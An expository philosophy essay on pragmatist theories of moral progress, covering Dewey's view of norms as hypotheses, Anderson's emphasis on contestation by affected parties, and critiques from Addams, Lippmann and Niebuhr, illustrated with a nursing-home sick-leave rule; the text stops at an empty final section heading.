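# Moral Progress as Collective Learning: Dewey, Anderson and Kitcher on Experiment and Protest

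## The question and the pragmatist answer

Moral progress is improvement in the rules by which people live together, or in how well people understand and keep those rules. The usual example is the end of slavery. Three hundred years ago, few people who were not slaves themselves thought slavery was wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson writes in *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013) that the belief that individuals have a right against enslavement became a nearly worldwide consensus during the nineteenth century. Most people now regard that change as something humanity learned. Pragmatism is a philosophical tradition that began in the United States. Pragmatists judge ideas by what happens when people act on them. In their account of moral learning, societies try out rules of conduct, find out whom the rules hurt, and revise them when those people push back.

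Four philosophers have developed this account from the early twentieth century to the present. John Dewey (1859–1952) argued that a judgment about what to value is a kind of hypothesis, which people test by acting on it. Cheryl Misak, of the University of Toronto, argues that anyone who sincerely holds a moral belief must answer to other people's experience, including that of people they would rather not hear from. Anderson, of the University of Michigan, applied Dewey's ideas to the history of abolition and concluded that much of the moral learning came from resistance from below. Philip Kitcher, who came to ethics from the philosophy of science, treats morality as a tool that human groups invented for living together and can improve as they improve other tools.

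### The problem of begging the question

How does anyone know that the change of mind about slavery was progress? It begs the question to argue that moral views improved because slavery is wrong and people who once accepted it now reject it. The premise that slavery is wrong is the very belief being assessed. A planter in 1800 could have started from the premise that slavery was acceptable and concluded that the abolitionists were a sign of moral decline. Any society that changes its mind will judge its old view by its new one and find the old one mistaken, so this test cannot distinguish progress from decline.

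John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who later became a clergyman, was deeply religious and had no scruples about the slave trade while he worked in it. Anderson opens a lecture with his story. According to the University of Bath's summary of the lecture, *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton came to look back on the trade in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He had no doubts about either view when he held it, so the strength of his later conviction cannot be what makes it the better view.

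None of these philosophers doubts that abolishing slavery was moral progress. Cases that are still disputed are harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* gives as examples the end of factory farming and the movement for "degrowth", which calls for rich economies to produce and consume less. People disagree about whether these changes are progress, and present beliefs can't settle the question because they are what is in dispute.

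One response is to start from a list of clear cases. The philosopher Dale Jamieson proposes that any plausible measure of progress must count these as gains: an end to slavery and war, less poverty and class privilege, wider freedom, more power for marginalized groups, and respect for animals and the natural world. Rival ethical theories can all accommodate this list, which is a point in its favor. Jamieson concedes, though, that it may simply reflect the liberal culture of his own time, since any hierarchical or warrior society counts as backward by this measure. Buchanan and Powell raise a related concern in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. They are wary of fixing the content of progress in advance because people can be wrong about what morality demands.

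### Judging how the change came about

Anderson looks at how people got from the old belief to the new one. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) argues that if a society changed its norms through learning or discovery, that gives us reason to believe the outcome is an improvement. People often reason this way outside ethics. A patient who doesn't know whether a drug works can still find out whether researchers ran a proper trial, in which neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was getting the drug. Researchers take that precaution because people who hope for a result tend to see it. Anderson draws this comparison herself in *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, an interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics. She cautions that a good moral inquiry, like a good trial, does not guarantee a true result, and only justifies more confidence in its conclusions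 than they would otherwise deserve.

Some philosophers go further and define progress partly by the process that produces it. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) point out that an architect who alters a design at random and happens to improve it has not made progress in designing the house. Anderson needs only the weaker claim that the way people arrived at a norm is evidence about whether the norm is good.

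Suppose a nursing home has a rule that any care assistant who calls in sick must find a colleague to cover the shift. The managers who wrote the rule think it fair because it treats all assistants alike and makes sure that residents never go without care. They have never had to follow it themselves, because no one has to cover for an absent manager. An assistant with a fever spends the morning phoning colleagues. Assistants with small children, who cannot return favors at short notice, run out of colleagues to ask, and some come to work ill.

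The sick-leave rule is a norm, meaning a shared rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. Anderson stresses that people in an actual society enforce these expectations, and that a principle that exists only on paper is not yet part of the society's moral life. An affected party is anyone whose life is changed by a norm or by its revision. Here the affected parties are the assistants, the managers and the residents, who may catch the fever. When the assistants complain, sign a petition or jointly refuse to make the telephone calls, they engage in contestation, which is resistance to a norm, in word or action, by people who object to it. Anderson calls this "contention" and includes argument, litigation, protest and revolution. Moral inquiry is the effort to find out which norms to live by, whether by one manager alone over a weekend or by the whole home over a year.

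Anderson treats a refusal to make telephone calls as evidence about whether a norm is right, as well as a form of pressure. Her argument depends on contractualism, the view that the principles of right and wrong are those that everybody could, in principle, agree to live by. If that is correct, whether people can accept a norm bears directly on whether it is right, and what they can accept is partly a matter of fact that nobody else can work out for them. One or two people's dislike of a norm shows very little, but Anderson argues that when hundreds of thousands organize against it, they supply strong evidence that people cannot will it together.

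A slaveholder could have replied that the agreement of slaves was never required, and a pragmatist who insists that it was is relying on a moral premise about who counts. That premise is still a moral one, though it is much weaker than "slavery is wrong" and many people who disagree about particular norms could accept it. Looking at the process therefore makes the pragmatist's argument less directly circular, but probably does not remove the circularity. Misak tries to derive the missing premise from the nature of belief itself, arguing that an inquirer may exclude no one.

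### Correcting bias and trying things out

Anderson names two ways societies discover better norms. One is to reduce bias, and the bias that concerns her most comes from power. People with unchecked power tend to mistake what they want for what is right, a tendency called power bias here. They distort the facts or the principle until the duty no longer seems to apply to them, often without noticing. Criticism alone may not reach them, because people who can act with impunity can also shut out their critics. Anderson therefore thinks the remedy has to include disruption by the people subject to the norm, such as strikes and boycotts that make it hard to carry on as usual. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, calls this a major advance on faith in pure reasoning but doubts that bias is the only obstacle. People can know that a norm is wrong and keep to it because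 their group expects them to, in which case removing the bias would not change the norm. A supervisor at the nursing home, for example, might privately think the sick-leave rule unfair but enforce it because every other supervisor does.

The other way is the experiment in living, John Stuart Mill's phrase for living under a new norm or institution and judging it by how that turns out. The nursing home could pay a few assistants to be on call for three months, then look at what it cost, whether residents went short of care, how many people still came in ill, and whether those on call found the arrangement tolerable. Who interprets the results matters a great deal, because managers left to themselves might count the cost and miss the illness. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor*, a study of the labor regimes that followed emancipation, that systematic moral biases are more likely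 to be corrected when all affected parties can help construct and interpret the experiment. So the two methods depend on each other, and a trial that excludes the people it affects is a poor one, even if it is otherwise careful.

### Discovery and custom

A newcomer may picture moral progress as discovery, like astronomers finding out that the Earth goes round the Sun. Philosophers call this position moral realism. Moral realists think some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks or does, and that progress consists in finding them, but they disagree about how this happens. Peter Singer thinks people find them by reasoning. If they set aside self-interest, custom and loyalty to their own group, they will see that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. Michael Huemer argues from the historical record. He sees slavery, torture, war, capital punishment and colonialism all in sharp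 decline, and thinks the best explanation of such a coherent shift is that the liberal values behind it are true. Thomas Nagel thinks the answer depends on the case. In his view, anyone who could recognize that reasons for action apply equally to oneself and to others could always have seen that slavery was wrong. But freedom of religion rests on ideas about the individual and the state that someone living under feudalism could not have reached through any amount of good reasoning.

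Pragmatists explain moral progress without appealing to fixed moral truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that people face problems in living together, that these problems change, and that some solutions are better than others. Kitcher speaks of "progress from" a bad situation, whereas a realist would speak of progress to a goal.

The disagreement over method matters more in practice than the one over metaphysics. Singer and Anderson both think that self-interest and custom distort moral judgment. Singer thinks the remedy is to step back from experience, but Anderson thinks this leaves the thinker with nothing to correct the distortion. She especially doubts the thought experiments that philosophers use to test principles. In a paper on abortion, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that human beings grow from seeds that drift in at the window and take root in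 the carpet, and asked whether a householder might vacuum them up. Anderson replies that a society in which people reproduced like that would be so unlike ours that we have no idea which moral rules would make sense in it. She also argues more broadly that intuitions about imagined cases deserve less trust than real deliberation. People often regret real decisions even after deliberating carefully with all the information, and an intuition about an imagined case only simulates deliberation, less seriously, because nobody expects to face the choice.

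The discovery view also faces some difficulty from history. If anyone who could reason could see that slavery was wrong, one would expect several societies to have found this out independently, as mathematicians in different countries have found the same theorems. The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, holds that there was no enduring or successful moral campaign against slavery before the British movement of the 1700s, although slaves themselves had periodically attacked the institution. Realists can fairly answer that powerful interests hid the truth, but they then concede a good deal to Anderson, whose methods are meant to get past those interests. Brown's point is awkward for pragmatists too, because a way of learning that produced one lasting campaign in several thousand years does not look very reliable, unless the conditions for it were nearly always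 missing.

The test of process is compatible with moral realism. A realist could use it to judge when a society has probably reached a moral truth.

The opposite view is that morality is only custom. The American social scientist William Graham Sumner stated it early and bluntly. One chapter of his *Folkways* (1906) is titled "The Mores Can Make Anything Right and Prevent Condemnation of Anything". In *The Mores of the Present and the Future*, he lists monogamy, anti-slavery and democracy simply as leading features of the customs of civilized society in his day. Philosophers now discuss this family of ideas as moral relativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines as the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group.

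The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* reports that, according to critics of relativism, the view implies that slavery counts as just by the norms of a slave society and that nobody can call one society better than another. The nineteenth century would then have brought moral change but no progress. Relativists can reply that Americans were already hearing arguments against slavery before the Civil War, and that they progressed by coming to accept what their own values implied. This reply works well enough for a country whose founding document declared all men equal, but it is less clear that it works for every change people want to call progress.

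Pragmatists and relativists both deny that there is a standard outside human practice. They differ because pragmatists regard a custom as an answer to some problem, and an answer can be bad even when everyone follows it. A relativist might say that the nursing home's sick-leave rule is fair by the home's own code, but the managers wrote that code. If a few people held great power over the rest when a group settled its standards, the weaker members may have gone along out of prudence, which gives the standards no moral authority. People's compliance with a norm is weak evidence that they accept it, unless they were in a position to refuse.

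That condition raises two questions. The first is what a society needs in order to learn in this way. This covers who has to take part, what they must be able to do besides talk, and how anyone can tell afterwards that learning took place. The second is what happens to the learning if people stop being its decisive participants. The care assistants get a hearing partly because the home cannot run a night shift without them. If machines did the lifting, washing and night rounds, the managers could wait out a strike indefinitely, whether or not the assistants were right about the rule.

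## Dewey treats moral norms as hypotheses, 1908 to 1939

A society can learn from trying out its norms only if experience can count against them. John Dewey spent three decades explaining how it could. During his lifetime the United States changed from a farming country into an industrial one and took in millions of immigrants, and he thought that customs from village life no longer fitted people's problems. He found moral philosophers little help because they were looking for one fixed principle to settle every case. He wanted a method for improving moral judgments that would keep working as circumstances changed.

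Dewey published a textbook, *Ethics*, with James Hayden Tufts in 1908. About two-thirds of the second edition (1932) was new, and Dewey wrote all of its chapters on ethical theory. He had already argued in "The Construction of Good," a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), that moral rules are hypotheses. He restated the theory in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), a 67-page monograph.

### Impulse, habit and the blocked habit

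Dewey began with how babies act. A hungry newborn at first cries without any aim, and cries in order to get milk only after finding that crying brings it. Dewey called the aimless activity impulse, and he thought other people's responses to it largely decide what a child comes to want. If parents answer every cry, the child's demands multiply without regard for anyone else, but if they answer selectively, the child learns to fit its demands to other people's. Anderson sets out this psychology in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*.

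A habit is a settled way of acting that people learn, mostly from those around them. The most important habits are customs, which a group shares and passes on to its children. For example, a group may give up a food because a disaster once followed eating it. Generations later, its members feel disgust at the food, though nobody remembers the reason. Habits spare people from thinking about everything they do, but they also work below awareness, so people can't drop them just by deciding to. Dewey thought it magical thinking to expect willpower to change a habit when people don't know what keeps it going.

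People start to reflect when a habit stops working, which may happen because they lack the usual means, circumstances have changed, or groups with different customs have to share a town. At first they feel only unease or frustration. Then they try to define the problem, imagine solutions and estimate where each would lead. The nursing home's sick-leave rule could work for years as a habit while the staff was large and everyone knew somebody who owed them a shift. After job cuts and a bad flu season, assistants call every number on the list without finding cover, and people begin to ask whether the rule makes sense.

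Dewey changed his mind about when this kind of reflection appears. In Frega and Levine's *John Dewey's Ethical Theory* (2020), the philosopher Gregory Pappas traces the change between the two editions of the textbook. Early in the century, many thinkers assumed that morality had evolved in a line from primitive custom to modern reflection, and Dewey's early work has traces of this assumption. By 1932 he regarded custom and reflection as two ways of acting that people combine in any period. On this later view, people in a modern factory town might think as little about their norms as people in any village, and an old custom might contain a good deal of earlier thought.

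### Valuing and value judgments

Dewey distinguished valuing a thing from judging that one ought to value it. Valuing, or "prizing", is liking something and tending to pursue it. A child who jumps up and down at the sight of an ice cream cone values it. Saying "I like ice cream" only reports the liking. A value judgment arises when someone asks whether the thing is worth wanting. A woman who notices that ice cream gives her a stomach ache might consider giving it up, taking pills or buying a lactose-free kind. If she decides that the lactose-free kind is best, she has made a value judgment, and it will change what she pursues from then on.

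Dewey pointed out in *The Construction of Good* that ordinary language already marks the difference. Saying that someone has eaten a thing reports a fact, while calling it edible predicts what it will do to people who eat it. He thought "desired" and "desirable" differ in the same way. The fact that people want something raises the question of whether it is desirable but does not settle it. Dewey wrote that only a child tries to settle it by repeating "I want it."

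A value judgment therefore has the form "if we did this, certain consequences would follow, and we would value them." It contains two predictions, one about what the action will cause and one about how people will regard the results once they have them. People test the judgment by acting on it and seeing whether both predictions come true. The first fails if the lactose-free ice cream upsets the woman's stomach, and the second fails if she dislikes the taste.

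Dewey thought moral rules have the same standing. He described a moral law as "a formula of the way to respond when specified conditions present themselves" and held that its soundness depends on what happens when people act on it. The sick-leave rule amounts to a hypothesis that if assistants find their own cover, residents will never go short of care and everyone concerned will find the arrangement acceptable. The managers could be right about the first prediction and wrong about the second. Dewey wrote that people ought to be as ashamed of holding a moral principle out of loyalty as of accepting a scientific theory out of reverence for Newton.

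A failed test does not show by itself what went wrong. A doctor whose treatment fails may need to try another drug or reconsider the diagnosis. Similarly, the managers may have blamed lazy staff when the real problem was too few staff. A successful test also proves less than it seems to, since nobody knows how the untried alternatives would have turned out. Dewey accepted that even the best-confirmed norm holds only provisionally. He also thought that argument alone could make a norm plausible enough to try but could never establish it.

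### How finding the means can change the end

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops an example from Dewey's account of how people think through a difficulty. A woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She first thinks she needs to jump across, or perhaps build a bridge. Neither idea is enough, so she looks for more facts, such as whether she can jump that far and whether there is a log nearby. She finds a log and works out that she could drag it to the narrowest part of the ditch and walk across. Her full description of the problem now also describes a solution.

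But the log is thin at one end, she has poor balance, and a fall would injure her badly, so the lake now looks less attractive. Then she sees a hungry-looking bear on the far side and decides she would rather stay where she is. She was only looking for a means to a definite end, but what she learned about the means, and about what would follow if she succeeded, gave her a good reason to give up the end.

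Dewey concluded that it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out what achieving it takes and what it leads to. The weight people give to the things they care about can't always be fixed in advance either. Suppose a man who usually buys cheap, durable suits is shopping for one to wear to job interviews. He may need this suit only once and it has to impress people, so he has to reconsider how much style matters.

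Norms have ends too. The nursing home's managers wanted every shift covered. If they learn that their way of covering shifts leaves feverish assistants caring for frail people, they may realize that they never wanted full shifts for their own sake. Dewey scorned people who profess an ideal but take no interest in the means to it. He compared them to someone who claims to love painting but despises canvas and brushes.

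### Three sources of moral evidence

The walker has only herself to consider, but a norm affects many people, so Dewey had to explain whose experience counts in testing it. He gave his answer in a lecture in Paris in November 1930. According to Fesmire (2018), in *Beyond Moral Fundamentalism*, Dewey proposed that moral life has three independent factors, which Fesmire labels aspiration, obligation and approbation. The main Western traditions had each taken one of them as basic and tried to derive the others from it. Dewey included the idea in the 1932 textbook in a less theoretical form, which he thought would suit undergraduates better.

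Aspiration concerns what a person wants after thinking about the drawbacks and consequences. Such reflective desires are evidence of what is good. Obligation comes from the claims that people make on one another because they live and work together. People experience these claims as demands, whereas a good attracts them. Dewey thought the right could not be derived from the good, even from the good of society as a whole. A person can reasonably be expected to serve the good of society only if that good already gives the person's own claims a fair place, which brings in the idea of right again. Approbation is the praise and blame of onlookers, and it too is independent of the other two. Welchman (2010), in *Dewey’s moral philosophy*, remarks that one can admire the courage of the mountaineer Edmund Hillary without wanting to copy him at all.

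All three bear on the sick-leave rule. A manager may want, on reflection, to be spared hours of telephoning. The assistants claim that someone with a fever should not have to do a manager's job. A resident's daughter, who sees a coughing assistant serve lunch, thinks badly of the home. Dewey held that none of these considerations automatically outranks the others and that they can always conflict. Critics often object that such a theory gives no clear guidance when guidance matters most. Dewey thought they were asking for a certainty that nobody can have. That is a fair reply to someone who wants a formula, but it does not help the assistants much against a manager who hears their claim and gives it little weight.

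Once people have lived under a norm, the evidence against it comes from the same three sources. People may regret what they did in following it, those it burdens may complain, and onlookers may disapprove. Each reaction counts against the hypothesis that people would value the norm's results and gives them a reason to revise the norm.

Dewey thought any of these reactions could mislead. Some regrets come from old habits that have not yet died away, some complaints are unreasonable, and some disapproval is mere dogmatism. He thought people should test these suspicions as hypotheses too. If the managers regret dropping the rule, they can wait to see whether the regret fades as they get used to the new arrangement. If they suspect that the assistants are asking too much, they can give them what they want for a month and see whether anyone else ends up worse off. The managers are not entitled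 to dismiss the complaint untested, any more than a chemist may discard a reading because it contradicts the theory.

People who dislike a complaint could easily use this safeguard as an excuse to keep calling for more tests, and in most institutions they also decide when testing ends. Dewey warned in 1932 that power can bias moral inquiry, and he concluded that the inquiry had to include all members of society, which is a large part of what he meant by democracy.

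### Whether the method needs a final end

The standard objection to Dewey is that his theory covers only means. To judge an action by its consequences, people need some way to judge those consequences, and if they judge them by their further consequences, the process never stops. It seems that something must be good in itself, and that people must know this before they start. Otherwise, the critics say, the theory tells people only how to get whatever they happen to want, and it would help a swindler as much as anyone else.

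Dewey replied that deliberation starts from a particular problem, not from a list of ultimate ends. He wrote in *Theory of Valuation* that valuation takes place "only when there is something the matter". A person in trouble already has activities under way, and the trouble limits what would count as a solution. Welchman gives the example of a mariner who must choose a port because a storm is ahead. One port is very safe but would delay the voyage and cost money, another is quicker but less safe, and the home port would also cost money but would let the crew see their families. The mariner can compare these ends sensibly because each is also a means to other things, such as finishing the voyage or keeping a willing crew. He doesn't need to appeal to a supreme good, and he stops deliberating when he finds a course that deals with the storm well enough.

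He does care about staying afloat, and he does not question that while the storm is coming. Dewey admitted that judgment eventually runs up against "the brute act of holding something dear". But a person can later question what they take for granted today, perhaps because of how today's decision turns out. The critic is wrong to assume that if every judgment relies on some value it does not examine, all judgments must rely on the same one.

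Welchman argues that such piecemeal reasoning need not leave people with inconsistent decisions, because a person's situation includes all the projects that person has in hand. A call about a sick child disrupts a lunch meeting, and it may also disrupt next week's lectures and an appointment with the vet. Anyone who takes all of these into account is already fitting decisions together. Habit supplies most of the remaining consistency.

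Dewey's reply stops the regress, but it is less successful against the charge that his method serves whatever people desire. A planter whose slaves keep running away has a problem, and armed patrols may solve it to his satisfaction. He may even revise his ends, as the woman at the ditch did, without asking whether he should own people. He describes his problem as a loss of property, and by Dewey's own account, the standard of success depends on how people describe their problem.

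Dewey can answer that the planter has left out most of the evidence. The slaves make claims on him, and those claims are moral evidence whatever he desires. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the evidence for judgments of right as the "socially authorized demands" of other people, and a slave society does not authorize a slave's demand for freedom. On a narrow reading of the phrase, that demand would not count as evidence. Dewey surely did not intend this, because he wanted principles that all could accept and thought that moral insight comes from every part of society. Welchman argues on his behalf that people who ignore the interests of those they depend on tend to provoke opposition and defeat their own purposes. But slaveholders in the Americas ignored such interests for more than three centuries, and many grew rich. Dewey's method therefore does more than serve existing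 desires only if its users already accept that everyone affected counts, and his account of deliberation does not by itself give the planter a reason to accept that.

### Being valued and being worth valuing

Later critics accepted that people can test whether they will value the results of a norm, but denied that this shows the results are worth valuing. In 1949 the American philosopher Morton White made the point by comparing desirability to color. An apple is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. That is a fact about how the apple looks under certain conditions, and it does not oblige anyone to do anything. If "desirable" similarly means "desired by people who know the causes and consequences of what they desire", then calling something desirable states a fact about what people want under certain conditions, and it is hard to see how that fact implies that anyone ought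 to desire it.

Dewey had insisted in *The Construction of Good* that a judgment about what is desirable makes a claim on future action and has more than factual force. White objected that Dewey had not justified this. A defender of Dewey can reply that the "ought" comes from the situation in which people make the judgment, since they have a problem and are asking what to do about it. Even a fact about color can guide action when something depends on it. A decorator matching paint, for example, should go by how it looks in daylight. If a critic still asks whether the result is really worth valuing, a pragmatist will ask what the doubt is about. There may be later consequences that nobody has noticed, or people nobody has consulted. These are reasons to keep inquiring, and once people have dealt with them, a pragmatist sees no further question.

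This seems right for the woman with the stomach ache. If she knows all the relevant facts and is content with her lactose-free ice cream, there's little sense in telling her that it may not be truly desirable. It is less convincing when some people enjoy the results and others are harmed, because the meaning of "we would value them" is then unclear until someone decides who "we" are.

People can also come to value bad things by getting used to them. Dewey used this point against hedonists, who measure right and wrong by pleasure and pain. Someone who persists in a course that at first causes pangs of sympathy will eventually stop feeling them, and the sum of pleasures will then look better. A trial of the sick-leave rule could succeed for the same bad reason, if the supervisors stopped minding the assistants' fevers. Dewey answered that the effects of an action include its effects on the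 person's character, and that we should trust the desires of people with foresight and wide sympathies. This comes close to assuming what he needs to prove, since somebody has to decide whose sympathies are wide enough. Complaints provide a partial check, because the assistants can still report their fevers after the supervisors stop minding, although those who have lost hope may not.

Pleasure in other people's suffering is a harder case, because most people think it vile even when it does no harm. Dewey said that a trait of character is a tendency to act in certain ways, and that people rightly judge this one by the cruelty it usually leads to. Laughing at the victims of an earthquake does not hurt them, but it strengthens the tendency in the person who laughs. He added that decent people hate such laughter without calculating and can endorse this reaction on reflection. His account gives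 the right verdict, but those who believe the laughter is bad whatever it leads to will still feel that he has given the wrong reason.

Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, raised a difficulty about the distinction between valuing and judging, on which Dewey's whole theory rests. If the two are entirely different kinds of thing, Dewey must explain how a judgment can correct a liking. If they differ only in degree, the theory may reduce to the view that values are just likings, or to the view that thought is all there is. In 1949 Dewey conceded that he had sometimes separated the two too sharply, and he described them as phases of one development. For example, a wine drinker who has learned what to notice likes a wine for reasons a beginner doesn't have, and separating the liking from the knowledge would be artificial. Eames thought that other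 parts of Dewey's philosophy could supply an answer but that Dewey had never worked one out.

In a review of *Theory of Valuation*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse recalled that the thinkers who first gave force to ideas such as the rights of man did not mean for observation to verify them, because the ideas did not refer to anything that was yet a fact. Dewey could reply that such an idea predicts how people will find life once they act on it. The practical limit is that someone has to act on it before the evidence exists, at some risk of being wrong. Nobody in a country that has always had slavery can observe how general freedom turns out there, and the trial came only with the emancipations of the nineteenth century.

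## Dewey's critics on experts and power, 1894 to 1935

When Dewey moved to Chicago in July 1894 to teach at its new university, a strike had stopped most of the city's railroads. George Pullman, who made railroad sleeping cars, housed his workers in a model town south of the city. During the recession that began in 1893, his company laid off a third of them and cut the pay of the rest by about a third, but did not lower their rents. They walked out on May 11, 1894, as Knight records in *Citizen*, a biography of the social reformer Jane Addams. Railroad workers across the country then refused to handle trains with Pullman cars. President Grover Cleveland sent in federal troops, about a dozen people died in the violence that followed, and by mid-July the workers had lost.

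Dewey wrote to his wife Alice that the strike was "a great thing and the beginning of greater", according to Ralston (2022), in *Jane Addams and John Dewey*. Addams was less enthusiastic. She ran Hull House, a settlement house where educated people lived in a poor immigrant district and offered their neighbors classes and practical help. She had tried to mediate the strike. The workers accepted arbitration, but Pullman said there was nothing to arbitrate.

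### Addams on needless antagonism

On October 9, Dewey gave a talk at Hull House, and that evening he and Addams discussed conflict. *Dewey, Women, and Weirdoes* (Cunningham, Granger and colleagues, 2007) prints his letters about it. Addams had just asked a rich donor for winter relief money, and he had told her she had behaved like an idiot by getting involved in the strike. She nevertheless told Dewey that antagonism was useless, harmful and unnecessary. She thought it always came from personal feelings that people added to their real differences, such as the enjoyment of doing something because others disliked it, and that the differences themselves would grow into unity if left alone.

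Dewey objected that some antagonisms were between institutions, such as labor and capital, and that people had to recognize them to see the truth. Addams said these were unreal too. Dewey told Alice that Addams had converted him "internally, but not really, I fear", because he could not believe that all the conflict in history was meaningless. By the next morning he thought he might have to "give it all up & start over again". On October 12 he wrote to Addams to withdraw his objection, adding that it was bad even to assume that antagonism might exist. He admitted the conversion was suspiciously sudden.

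It did not last, at least not in that form. Dewey supported American entry into the First World War, which Addams opposed, and in 1922 he called conflict "the gadfly of thought". Ralston concludes that Addams valued only harmony, whereas Dewey thought conflict useful because it disturbs a settled state and makes people inquire. On that view, a strike can prompt inquiry in a company town, just as a blocked habit does in one person.

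Addams gave her account of the strike in an 1895 speech, later published as "A Modern Lear". She compared Pullman to Shakespeare's King Lear, who expects gratitude from his daughter and cannot understand that she has principles of her own. Pullman assumed he knew what his workers needed. He built a church, for example, that no congregation could afford to keep renting. He did not let the workers form a union, so they had no organized way to tell him he was wrong. Addams thought he had probably meant well at first, but years of getting his own way had left him unable to imagine being at fault. She also blamed the workers for leaving employers out of their idea of emancipation. Dewey called the essay one of the greatest things he had ever read.

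The speech is hard to reconcile with Addams's claim that conflicts between labor and capital are unreal. Pullman's company required a return of at least 4 percent on the town, so lower rents would have cost it money even if everyone had felt goodwill. But Addams was surely right that Pullman's wounded pride made the conflict worse. Her main lesson was that people who do good to others without their consent stop learning what those others need. Dewey later made the same argument against government by experts.

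### Lippmann's case against the all-knowing citizen

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, had come to doubt that voters could direct a modern government. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that people act on a simplified picture of the world, drawn largely from newspapers and stereotypes, and he wanted independent experts to supply officials with facts. He went further in *The Phantom Public* (1925), comparing the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row who can't quite stay awake.

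Lippmann supported this with figures from Chicago's mayoral election of 1923, in which only 723,000 of about 1.4 million eligible people voted. Researchers interviewed thousands of the nonvoters, and about a quarter said they were not interested. Lippmann sympathized with them. He spent most of his own time on public affairs and still could not form an opinion worth having on every question. A conscientious citizen would have to study farm credit in Montana one day and the Brooklyn subways the next.

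Lippmann thought better schools would not solve this, because problems change faster than teachers can teach them, and good morals would not solve it either. He told the story of a professor who walks into a tree at twilight, raises his hat and says, "Excuse me, sir, I thought you were a tree." The professor has perfect manners but gets his facts wrong, and Lippmann thought a voter faced with a tariff bill was in much the same position.

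Lippmann distinguished insiders, whose position lets them understand a problem and act on it, from outsiders, who can only judge from a distance. He did not think that experts were better or cleverer people, and even a brilliant scientist is an outsider on most questions. He thought outsiders should leave the substance of policy to insiders and step in only when the insiders can't settle a dispute. They should then side against the party least willing to submit its claims to an inquiry and accept the result, or stay neutral if no such simple test applies.

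Lippmann's proposal is more democratic than it may sound. In 1894 a Chicagoan who knew nothing about railroad cars could have applied his test and sided with the workers, since they accepted arbitration and Pullman refused it. But the test would not have shown whether the rents were fair, and an employer could pass it by agreeing to an inquiry he expected to control.

### Where the shoe pinches

Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's description of the public but rejected his conclusion. He replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the wearer of a shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", although a shoemaker may know better how to fix it. He argued that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are meant to serve, which makes their knowledge worse. Dewey valued elections mainly because politicians who need votes have to consult and persuade people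 beforehand, which reveals people's troubles.

He also thought that if ordinary people were as ignorant and unruly as the critics claimed, they would hardly submit quietly to government by experts. What people can judge depends on the knowledge circulating around them. A mechanic in the 1920s could talk about ohms and amperes, which Isaac Newton could not. Citizens did not have to carry out investigations themselves, only to judge what the findings meant for their common concerns. Dewey thought nobody could tell how well they would do this while secrecy and propaganda kept the facts from them.

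The image of the shoe illustrates why experts need evidence they cannot produce on their own. A shoemaker can measure a foot exactly and still not know that it hurts. The managers of the nursing home could study every shift record without learning what it is like to phone a dozen colleagues while running a fever. If a norm is partly a prediction that people will find its results acceptable, as Dewey held, those people's reports are part of the test.

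But the image still leaves much for the shoemaker to decide. The wearer may not know why the shoe pinches, or whether to ask for softer leather or see a doctor. Someone who has worn tight shoes since childhood may think all shoes feel that way. A norm is also like a shoe that many people must wear at once, so loosening it for one person may make it pinch another. Somebody then has to choose between them, and the image gives no basis for deciding who.

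Lippmann could have accepted all of this, because his doubts were mostly about bystanders. The care assistants feel the sick-leave rule whenever they are ill, but a voter who pays more for a coat because of a tariff notices only the price and may blame the shop. Dewey also thought that modern publics often fail to recognize themselves because the causes of their troubles are so distant. He hoped that social research, open publication of the facts and a revival of local communities would help, but he said little about how to bring them about.

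Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an “epistemic argument” for democracy?*, identifies a further limit. Dewey's reply works against officials who want to serve the public, because they defeat that purpose by shutting people out, but it gives officials with other aims no reason to listen. Taken alone, it also leaves open whether experts could discover people's needs in some other way. A shoemaker with a good enough pressure gauge might not have to ask, and institutions that collect data on whole populations now have something like that gauge.

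Dewey wrote that officials must hear about people's needs in ways that force them to take those needs into account, but he did not explain what would force them to.

### Niebuhr on reason and power

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that injustice lasted mainly because dominant groups benefited from it. He had been a pastor in Detroit for thirteen years while the car industry transformed the city, and he had seen how little sermons did for its workers. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), he presented Dewey as a leading example of a mistake common among educators and social scientists, who blamed injustice on ignorance and expected it to shrink as social science caught up with physics. Dewey did put much of his hope for change in schools, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because children have not yet formed rigid habits.

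His argument began with the difference between individuals and groups. Individuals can sometimes put another person's interests before their own, because sympathy and conscience have some influence on people who deal with each other directly. Classes and nations find this much harder. Their members seldom meet the people the group harms, and they can feel unselfish when they sacrifice for the group, even if the group behaves selfishly.

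Niebuhr did not expect reason to correct this, because people also use reason to defend their interests. Privileged groups persuade themselves that their privileges are a reward for some special service or that they benefit society as a whole, and education may only make them better at persuading themselves. He concluded that argument alone would never end social injustice, and that power had to be challenged by power.

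Niebuhr thought coercion could be nonviolent, and he admired Gandhi's campaigns in India. He thought white Americans would not grant Black Americans equal rights unless forced to, and suggested that Black Americans could boycott banks and stores that discriminated against them. He also feared that the oppressed could become unjust once they had power, so he wanted reason and conscience to restrain the struggle.

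The Pullman strike fits Niebuhr's view of dominant groups well, since no argument moved Pullman. It also shows a weakness in his remedy of challenging power with power. The workers did this and lost because the federal government had more power. Their defeat showed who was stronger but gave no evidence about whether the rents were fair. This matters a great deal for pragmatists, who want to explain how a society finds out what is right, but less for Niebuhr, who already believed that justice required greater equality and was asking how to get it.

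### Dewey's reply and how much it concedes

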